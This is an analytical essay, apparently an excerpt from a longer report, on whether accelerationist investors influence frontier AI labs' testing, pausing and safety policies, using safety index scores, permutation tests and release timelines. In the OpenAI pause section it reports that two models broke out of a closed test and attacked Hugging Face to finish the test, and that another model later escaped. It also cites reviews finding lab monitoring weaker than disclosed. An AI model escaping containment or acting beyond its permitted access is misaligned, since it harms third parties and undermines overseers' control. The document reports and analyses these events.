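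For other labs and later years, the first case is more realistic. Venture partners talk to founders by phone and over dinner, investment contracts are usually confidential, and at least one Anthropic investor said the company had asked for silence. Reporters also tend to call investors during a crisis. They are much less likely to hear that an investor thought six weeks of testing seemed excessive for a minor upgrade, though belief and profit are most likely to diverge in decisions like that.

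Even a complete archive of correspondence would not show when founders guess what their investors want, or when funds pick founders who already agree with them. If a16z backed Murati's lab because she already agreed with it, its messages to her might be entirely about hiring and computing power.

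## Comparisons between labs with different investors

Investors can influence a lab without leaving a written record, but their influence should still show in what the lab does. If money from accelerationist investors makes labs less careful, the labs that took it should have worse safety records, on average, than the labs that didn't.

### Who has invested in which lab

Under the coding rule, an investor counts as accelerationist if the people who would exercise its control rights had stated accelerationist beliefs before investing. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) meets this rule from mid-2023, when Andreessen published his essay dismissing AI risk, followed by the Manifesto. The firm's 2021 purchase of OpenAI shares is therefore too early to count, but its investment in the OpenAI round that closed in March 2026 does count. OpenAI named a16z as one of that round's co-leads. The firm also led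 Mistral's December 2023 round, joined rounds at xAI and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and led Thinking Machines' first round in 2025.

The other candidate is Founders Fund, a venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded. Thiel has complained about technological stagnation for well over a decade, and in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times he argued for going ahead with AI because the alternative was more stagnation. In February 2026 Anthropic named Founders Fund a co-lead of its $30 billion funding round.

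The safety scores below are overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's valuation is its market value after one day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). xAI has no separate valuation because it belongs to SpaceX. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists it under its new name, SpaceXAI. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts SpaceX at $1.75 trillion when it listed in June and notes that its rocket business makes it hard to compare with Anthropic.

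| Lab | Main outside investors | Accelerationist investor? | Founder control? | Valuation; revenue | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, venture funds | Founders Fund | Yes | $1.3tn (Nov 2026); $16.8bn in the third quarter | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank, venture funds | a16z | No | $852bn (Mar 2026); about $2bn a month | 2.28 |
| Google | Public shareholders | No | Yes | Listed; Alphabet earned $403bn in 2025 | 2.01 |
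| Meta | Public shareholders | No, but Andreessen is a director | Yes | Listed; $201bn in 2025 | 1.32 |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | a16z | Probably | SpaceX: $1.75tn (June 2026) | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer | None known | Yes | Not public | 0.47 |
| Mistral | ASML, a16z, Lightspeed | a16z | Unclear | €11.7bn (Sept 2025); over $400m a year | 0.33 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Greenoaks, a16z, Sequoia | a16z | Not public | $32bn (Apr 2025); not public | Not graded |
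| Thinking Machines | a16z, Nvidia | a16z | Reportedly | $12bn (July 2025); not public | Not graded |

Private labs usually announce valuations only when they raise money, so some of these figures are more than a year old.

Six of the nine labs have an accelerationist investor. The other three, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, pay for their AI work out of a parent company's or founder's profits. No lab in the table has raised venture money only from neutral funds. Comparing labs with and without accelerationist investors therefore means comparing labs that depend on venture capital with labs that don't, and that dependence alone could explain any difference between them.

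Counting only a16z as an ideological investor gives a slightly better contrast, because it moves Anthropic into the group of labs without one. But Anthropic is then the only venture-funded lab in that group, and its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the comparison can't show how neutral investors affect a lab's decisions.

### How the safety scores are made

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight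 to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, took a narrower approach. They scored twelve safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded the passage that justified it and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

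Those low scores matter when predicting a release decision from a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, so their standards could all fall together. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality or checking that the company kept it.

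Anthropic leads both rankings, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading.

Neither scoring system measures how long a lab tests a model before release or what share of its computing power goes to safety. A lab could cut its testing from six weeks to nine days and keep the same grade, as long as it still published its results and gave outside testers access. So even a clear link between investors and scores would be indirect evidence about how investors affect release and safety decisions.

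The index also counts some of the supposed causes as part of the result. One governance indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Others cover whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how the company lobbies on AI safety laws. Suppose two labs test their models identically, but one has a founder who dismisses AI risk and attracts an accelerationist fund. That lab would score lower because of what its founder says, and a researcher might mistake the difference for an effect of the fund. The grades for xAI and Anthropic differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B and xAI an F.

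Rankings also vary by domain. Meta ranks fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But in current harms, the domain closest to measured outcomes, Meta has a D- and both of those companies have a C-.

A bigger difficulty is that grades based on public documents reward companies for publishing them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a lab that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Answering its survey is also one of the indicators. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers had more serious complaints, including that they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but some of the fall may be due to the missing survey response.

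Anthropic's documents suggest how far disclosure and protection can differ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what the company's August 2026 risk report said about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

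Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the best grade for information sharing, but anyone grading its monitoring from public documents would have rated it too highly. METR learned this only because Anthropic showed it the internal report, and Anthropic let METR publish the review uncut despite having the right to veto or redact it. A lab that shows outsiders nothing will never receive that kind of criticism. Grades based on public documents could therefore be too high for either an open lab or a closed one.

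Sometimes labs disclose less out of caution. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. A lab worried about a race and a lab protecting its lead would both have reason to keep such details private, and both would score lower on an index that rewards openness.

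Those redactions left METR's conclusions intact. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. How a lab applies such a threshold affects its release decisions far more directly than whether it has published one.

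### Andreessen Horowitz's five labs

Comparing labs in a single fund's portfolio is one way to hold investors' beliefs constant. a16z owns shares in five labs that have behaved very differently. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models and publishes long reports on their dangers. xAI has a failing grade. Mistral became known for models that anyone can download, and has the lowest score in the index. Safe Superintelligence announced at its founding in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines' first product, in October 2025, was a tool for customizing other developers' open models.

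The scores of the three a16z-backed labs that the Future of Life Institute graded span 1.95 points, while the scores of all nine companies it graded span 2.33. Whether a16z has invested in a lab is therefore almost no help in predicting its score. The difference between OpenAI and xAI must come mostly from something else, such as their founders, legal structures or customers.

This comparison can't rule out an effect that is the same at every lab. If a16z's investment had lowered each lab's score by half a point, the three scores would still be 1.95 points apart.

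The scores give some support to the idea that a16z influences the labs it invests in. It probably had the most say at Mistral, where it led an early round and its then partner Anjney Midha joined the board, and Mistral has the worst score of the three. OpenAI has the best score, and a16z owns only a small part of it, while a nonprofit appoints its directors. But with three labs, the one where a16z had the most say would come last one time in three even if the firm had no effect. The index also criticizes Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI. Founders with those opinions would probably have run a low-scoring lab whoever funded it, and might well have preferred an investor who agreed with them.

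a16z's investment in Safe Superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the idea that the firm picks labs that move fast. A partner who thinks that every month of delay causes deaths should dislike a plan to release nothing for years. But they might also like the plan, because a lab that skips products can put all its computing power into research and may reach its goal sooner. A famous founder and a small chance of an enormous return could also be enough reason for a venture fund to invest.

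Funds with no reputation for accelerationism have equally mixed portfolios. Lightspeed led Mistral's first funding round in 2023. According to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, it also led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025, so one fund has led rounds for labs at both the top and the bottom of the safety index. KSL also reports that Salesforce Ventures has invested in both Anthropic and Cohere, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed. These funds seem to have invested in promising AI companies when they had the chance, regardless of the companies' attitude to safety, and a16z may have done the same.

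### Google and Meta, which need no venture money

Google funds its AI research mostly from advertising and its other businesses, so it doesn't depend on venture capital. Yet it scores lower on safety than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both raised enormous sums from outside investors. This suggests that the need for venture capital isn't the main reason labs cut corners. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Competition is the obvious explanation, though Google's shareholders also want a return.

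The labs have also changed in similar ways despite having very different owners. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually gave up earlier bans on military uses of their models. Four separate groups of investors are unlikely to have caused the same retreat, whereas competition or a change in government policy would affect all four companies at once. Accelerationist investors could still have contributed through politics, but that influence can't be detected by comparing labs.

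Meta is a poor example of a lab without accelerationists. It no longer takes venture money, but Andreessen joined its board in 2008, and Thiel, its first major outside investor, was a director until 2022. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to overrule any director, so Andreessen and Thiel could influence its decisions only by persuading him.

Meta's policy on releasing models has changed direction since early 2023. That February it offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, although the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, soon leaked. In June Andreessen argued in his essay on AI risk that open-source AI should spread freely. In July Meta released Llama 2 and let almost any business use its weights. Two years later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence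 lab, without publishing the weights.

The 2023 change fits what Andreessen wanted, and it came a month after he published his views. But Meta had its own reasons. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models, and that it didn't want to rely on a competitor's closed system. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also argued for openness. Meta later moved toward closed models, against Andreessen's public position, while he was still a director. His presence on the board can't explain why the policy changed twice, although his advice might have changed too.

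The need to earn money from AI is the simplest explanation for both changes. Meta lost little by giving models away when they were a tool for its other products, and doing so hurt rivals that sold theirs. Once it was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, it had more reason to charge for its models. Its safety score doesn't help much in separating these explanations. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest index, partly because it published a fuller safety framework, and Andreessen was on the board before and after.

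### Founders Fund in Anthropic

An accelerationist fund has invested in Anthropic, the lab with the best safety score, which allows the opposite test. If investors' beliefs strongly affected labs, Anthropic's safety might be expected to have suffered.

Founders Fund had very little leverage, however. Anthropic's February 2026 round raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so the investors in it together received about 7.9% of the company. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and Founders Fund was one of several co-leads. Founders Fund is not on KSL's list of Anthropic's main investors or on the one that Anthropic (2026) published with its $65 billion round in May. After the listing, no outside shareholder could outvote the founders and the trust anyway.

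Founders Fund also invested late. Anthropic raised its first institutional money, $124 million, in a 2021 round led by Jaan Tallinn, who worries about AI risk. It chose its mission, set up its trust and wrote its first safety policies while it was small and few investors were willing to fund it. By the time Founders Fund invested, Anthropic could choose among many of the world's largest funds.

This makes the case weak evidence about how investors influence labs, but useful evidence about how they select them. Founders Fund bought shares in Anthropic even though the company is famous for warning about AI, which suggests that accelerationist funds don't back only founders who share their views. Allowing for the new stock Anthropic has issued since, those shares had roughly tripled in value by the first day of public trading. Thiel's firm had also invested in DeepMind more than a decade earlier,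 when DeepMind's founders were already talking about the dangers of advanced AI. The fund seems to care more about expected profit than about agreement on risk.

Anthropic's conduct over the past year doesn't clearly support either explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, among them strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included dropping the promise to pause unilaterally, heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

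An accelerationist shareholder would probably have welcomed much of what Calvin objected to, but so would a shareholder who only wanted the company to grow. Nothing on Calvin's list concerns Founders Fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures Amodei named were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Some of the measures, such as the company's support for California's AI safety law in 2025, came before Founders Fund invested.

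### Labs that share the same owners

Comparing labs by investor requires some labs that have a certain kind of investor and some that don't. Labs without a given kind are becoming rarer as funding rounds grow, because a lab that wants $30 billion or $65 billion has to ask almost every investor. KSL notes that the investment firm ICONIQ has backed Anthropic and OpenAI, and that D1 Capital owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX. Sequoia, which co-led Anthropic's May round, has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that took part in the same round, has also backed OpenAI and xAI. Founders Fund was an early investor in SpaceX and later bought shares in OpenAI.

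The labs also have business ties with each other. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic announced in May that it would rent computing power from SpaceX at the Colossus data centers that xAI built, so SpaceX now earns money from a rival's growth.

Investors' influence is harder to detect by comparing labs when the labs share investors. Suppose accelerationist funds own 2% of one lab and 1% of another. If influence is proportional to ownership, and full accelerationist ownership would shorten testing by 20 days, these stakes would shorten testing by 0.4 days at the first lab and 0.2 days at the second. The difference of 0.2 days, or about five hours, would be too small to detect among labs whose testing windows differ by weeks for other reasons. And if a partner who owns shares in both labs persuaded both founders to test for a week less, the difference between the labs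 would not change.

Owning stakes in several labs can also change what a profit-seeking investor wants. Suppose a month's delay at one lab would shift $1 billion of profit to its main rival. A fund that owns 1% of only the delayed lab would lose $10 million, while a fund that owns 1% of both would lose nothing and so have less reason to object. Ideologically neutral funds can therefore apply very different amounts of pressure, and sorting investors only by belief would hide this difference.

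Going public spreads ownership further. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing and that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in both, and funds that track the whole stock market will own them too.

### What seven labs can show

Suppose a researcher ignores these problems and has reliable safety scores for seven labs, three of which have accelerationist investors. Those three have the worst scores. How likely would this result be if investors made no difference?

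A permutation test considers every way the labels could have been assigned. There are 35 ways to choose three labs out of seven, and only one picks out exactly the three worst. Chance alone would therefore produce this result one time in 35, a probability (*p*) of 0.029. Researchers commonly treat results with *p* below 0.05 as too unlikely to attribute to chance.

One reviewer's grade could change that result. If it made the third-worst and fourth-worst labs swap places, two of the 35 groupings would be at least as extreme, and *p* would rise to 0.057. Even without a swap, *p* is 0.029 only if the researcher had decided beforehand to look for worse scores. An accelerationist who counts deaths from accidents could favor more caution than an ordinary fund does, so a fair test should also allow for better scores, which doubles *p* to 0.057.

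Accounting for founder control weakens the test further. Suppose founders control four of the seven labs, and that two of those four and one of the other three have accelerationist investors. The researcher should then compare founder-controlled labs only with each other, and likewise for the rest. There are six ways to choose two labs out of four and three ways to choose one out of three, which makes 18 possible groupings. The lowest possible *p* is therefore one in 18, or 0.056, so seven labs could never meet the usual 0.05 threshold, however harmful accelerationist money was.

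The actual scores, which the table gives for seven labs, are far from a perfect ordering. If only a16z counts as accelerationist, the three labs it backs rank second, fifth and seventh. Their average is about half a point lower than the other four's, but 11 of the 35 possible groups of three labs would average as low or lower. The result also depends heavily on which investors are coded as accelerationist.

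| Labs coded as accelerationist-backed | Their average score | Average of the rest | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI, Mistral | 1.09 | 1.62 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Anthropic | 1.48 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI, xAI | 1.47 | 1.36 | 0.71 |

If Founders Fund is counted as an accelerationist investor, Anthropic joins the group and the gap reverses, so labs with accelerationist money look safer. Removing Mistral also reverses the gap, and Midha's more careful views about when to release a model are a reason to remove it.

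The choice of labs affects the results less. Leaving out DeepSeek, which works under very different laws, lowers the first *p* to 0.20. Adding Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as labs without accelerationist investors gives 0.27. These results don't show that investors' beliefs have no effect, because seven to nine labs are too few to detect any effect that isn't very large.

Separating the real labs by founder control leaves almost nothing to compare. Founders control Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and probably xAI. They don't control OpenAI, and Mistral's position is unclear. If Mistral is grouped with OpenAI, a16z has backed both labs in that group, so it has no lab without accelerationist money to compare them with. The only thing that can then vary is which of the five founder-controlled labs takes xAI's place, so there are five possible groupings and the lowest possible *p* is 0.20.

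## Changes within labs before and after new money

A lab that sells shares to a new investor usually keeps its founders, its mission and most of its staff. Comparing the lab before and after the sale therefore avoids a problem with comparing labs such as xAI and Anthropic, whose founders never agreed about safety. If a lab shortens its tests soon after an accelerationist fund buys shares, the founders' long-held beliefs can't explain the change, because they held the same beliefs when the tests were longer.

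Other things can still change when new money arrives. Suppose a lab cuts its tests from 30 days to 20 after a fund invests. Over the same months, a second lab with no new investors cuts its tests from 30 days to 22. Whatever shortened the second lab's tests probably shortened the first lab's too, so the fund can account for only about two of the ten days. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two labs would have changed by the same amount without the fund, which is a strong assumption for companies that release different models in different months.

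For frontier labs, the most likely common causes are the models, rivals' release dates and governments. A more capable model can do more damage and needs more testing, though a lab that has automated its tests can run them faster. A rival's launch can lead every other lab to shorten its schedule, and a government can suddenly force a model off the market.

The timing of a funding round can also distort before-and-after comparisons. A lab that normally tests for 30 days might release a model after 20 to impress investors before a round, then test the next one for 28. Comparing those two releases would suggest that the new investors had made the lab more careful. Founders also sometimes change their minds first and then look for investors who agree.

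### How OpenAI's tests got shorter

OpenAI's testing periods are the best documented because staff and outside testers complained about them to reporters. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had only nine days to run more safety tests than they had planned. The Washington Post put the figure at a week and quoted an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The Financial Times also reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

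| Date | Money and investors | Tests, rules and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | a16z and Founders Fund join a share purchase of about $300m | GPT-4 comes out after about six months with testers |
| December 2023 | – | First Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | – | GPT-4o comes out after about nine days of tests |
| October 2024 | Thrive leads a $6.6bn round | – |
| March 31, 2025 | SoftBank leads a $40bn round | – |
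| April 2025 | – | Some testers get less than a week with o3; second version of the framework |
| March 2026 | a16z co-leads a round at a valuation of $852bn | – |
| August 2026 | Shareholders complain about slow growth | Two-week pause in some training |
| September 2026 | – | OpenAI rates Astra a Critical cyber risk; second pause |
| October 2026 | – | OpenAI describes resuming frontier training |

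OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners on GPT-4o, and that automation had made its later tests more efficient. Some of the reduction was probably reasonable, because GPT-4 was a big advance on anything the public could use, while GPT-4o was mainly faster, cheaper and better at handling speech. Some of the figures also describe outside testers' access and others the time OpenAI's own staff had for testing, but a fall from about 180 days to nine is too large for that difference to explain.

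The order of events gives the accelerationist explanation some support. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, TechCrunch reported that a16z and Founders Fund were among the firms buying about $300 million of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $27–29 billion. A year later, the reported testing window for GPT-4o was far shorter than GPT-4's. But the buyers together got only about 1% of OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled. The coding rule also excludes a16z's purchase because it came about two months before Andreessen's essay dismissing AI risk, though there is a better case for counting Founders Fund.

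The Journal's account points to competition with Google instead. OpenAI's executives wanted to show GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and did so on May 13, 2024, the day before it opened. A small shareholder's investment the previous year can't explain that date. People who spoke to the Financial Times also blamed competition for the short tests in 2025.

OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank on March 31, 2025, and loosened its written rules about two weeks later. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. According to the Journal, a fuller analysis after GPT-4o's launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

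SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Enthusiasm for that goal doesn't imply a belief that safety restraints mostly do harm, so SoftBank is at most a doubtful case of an accelerationist investor. Fifteen days is also very little time to draft a new safety policy, although OpenAI had known for some weeks that the money was probably coming. The provision about other developers addresses a different concern, competition. That same spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of its safety documentation with no new investor to please, so at least some of OpenAI's haste probably had a cause that affected Google too.

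### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI first had to act on that rule in August 2026.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of material that would help them complete the test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

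Eleven days later the company announced a wider slowdown. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes a pause that was about to begin, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the past tense. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, but only for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

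In the statement, OpenAI also gives a rare public estimate of safety investment: its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company had previously concentrated monitoring on the projects it considered riskiest and left some work with tools unmonitored. It says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks even though its shareholders were asking for more growth and a16z, an accelerationist investor, had put new money into the company less than five months earlier as co-lead of its March round. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relays reports that some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's second quarter. Revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, or about $1.84 for every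 dollar of revenue. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

Shareholders may not have lost much, however. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and the pause would affect later ones, so sales in the next few months were fairly safe. Some users quoted by Liu suspected a marketing exercise, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, but a bad training run wouldn't explain why OpenAI also took on extra monitoring costs across the rest of its research.

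Astra got a longer evaluation than GPT-4o. OpenAI had preliminary results by August 7, and its *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, reports further evaluations and confirms the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model. The evaluation therefore spanned at least 25 days. Because those dates don't cover the full testing period and Astra was a much more dangerous model, the increase since 2024 is poor evidence that a16z's money made OpenAI careful, though slightly better evidence that the money didn't stop OpenAI from being careful.

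SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, dates a second, broader halt to training at OpenAI to September 20, after another model got out of a closed environment. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson also mentioned a recent pause, but the exact date comes from the SnipVote summary. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defenses.

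OpenAI is now replacing the rule that slowed it down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new Preparedness Framework is coming. The proposals so far would add requirements, although a company that rewrites a rule just after it starts to cost money may be trying to escape it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to document a training run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning.

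### Anthropic's new policy and its February round

Reporters have published much less about how long Anthropic tests its models, so its timeline depends on policies, withdrawals and announced delays.

| Date | Money and investors | Rules, withdrawals and delays |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4bn | First Responsible Scaling Policy |
| February 12, 2026 | $30bn round; Founders Fund is a co-lead | – |
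| February 24, 2026 | – | Third version drops the promise to pause unilaterally |
| May 28, 2026 | $65bn round at a valuation of $965bn | – |
| June 12 – July 1, 2026 | – | US government forces the withdrawal of two models |
| September 2026 | Anthropic postpones marketing its shares | Amodei calls for an industry slowdown |
| November 19, 2026 | Shares start trading | – |
| November 30, 2026 | – | Amodei announces a training delay of at least six weeks |

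Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties training and releases to safety measures, on September 19, 2023. The company promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Six days later, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Few people would conclude from this timing that Amazon's money caused the policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic again changed its policy around the time of a large investment, but this time it weakened the policy. It announced its $30 billion round on February 12 and published the third version of the policy on February 24. According to Time, the company kept only a narrower promise, to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that sets no binding rules for models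 Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic weakened its safety rule twelve days after Founders Fund invested, the shortest gap in either timeline between an accelerationist's investment and such a change. Founders Fund could have asked Anthropic to drop its promise during the negotiations before the round. But the fund's stake was small, and GIC, Coatue and the other buyers invested at the same time, so the dates can't separate the effect of Founders Fund's beliefs from the effect of $30 billion.

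Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Companies have an obvious reason to cite competition rather than investor pressure, but Kaplan's explanation fits the similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic was also refusing to give in to the Pentagon that same week, which makes it harder to argue that new shareholders had made its founders unwilling to lose business over safety.

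### The models the government withdrew

In June 2026, two weeks after its $65 billion funding round, Anthropic took its two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. A mechanical before-and-after comparison would count this as increased caution after new shareholders arrived.

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Investors had no reason to want this, since withdrawn models earn no revenue, and Anthropic's need for revenue would have kept both on sale. Competition can't explain the withdrawal either. The episode belongs in the timeline only as a warning that government action can distort the data.

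OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a comparable public order. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. From mid-2026 onward, a long gap between a model's completion and its release could mean that the lab was testing it, that officials had asked for time, or both. Someone who counted such a gap as the lab's testing time could attribute a change to investors when the government had caused it.

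### Anthropic's share offering and the training delay

Anthropic's finances changed greatly when it went public on November 19. It sold shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50, CBS News reported. The shares closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, increasing the sale from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

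Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment. The models already on sale were unaffected.

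On its face, Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining is good evidence that shareholders don't set its pace. A listed company's owners can sell within seconds of bad news, and Anthropic's early backers still cared about the share price, because existing holders had sold only about 24 million of the 1.13 billion shares in the offering. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

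But a company has the most reason to please investors before it takes their money. By November 30 Anthropic had sold about $118 billion of new stock, and its founders had just acquired 50.1% of the general vote. If the company had needed another round in December, a delay would have been riskier. The listing therefore increased return pressure by exposing Anthropic to daily trading, but also reduced it by removing the immediate need for cash.

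The date of the decision would help show which mattered more, but Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided." An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, so the company had decided no later than five days after the listing. If it decided before the listing, the founders chose to delay while the offer price was still uncertain, though the decision could have lowered the price only if buyers knew about it.

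Anthropic could probably afford the delay. For illustration, if the next model would add 10% to revenue of about $67 billion a year, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion in sales, less than 1% of what the company had just raised. The cost would be higher if a rival used those weeks to win customers permanently.

The delay may also do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic has stopped one training run for six weeks but not its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and apply the improvements in January.

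Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay may matter a lot to a company competing for customers but barely change the date when AI becomes dangerous. This difference also affects what we can infer about investors from the episode. An accelerationist who accepted Lifland's estimate would have little to object to, because they would expect the public to get the benefits of advanced AI only a few days later. An investor seeking profit might mind more, because the next product could be six weeks late.

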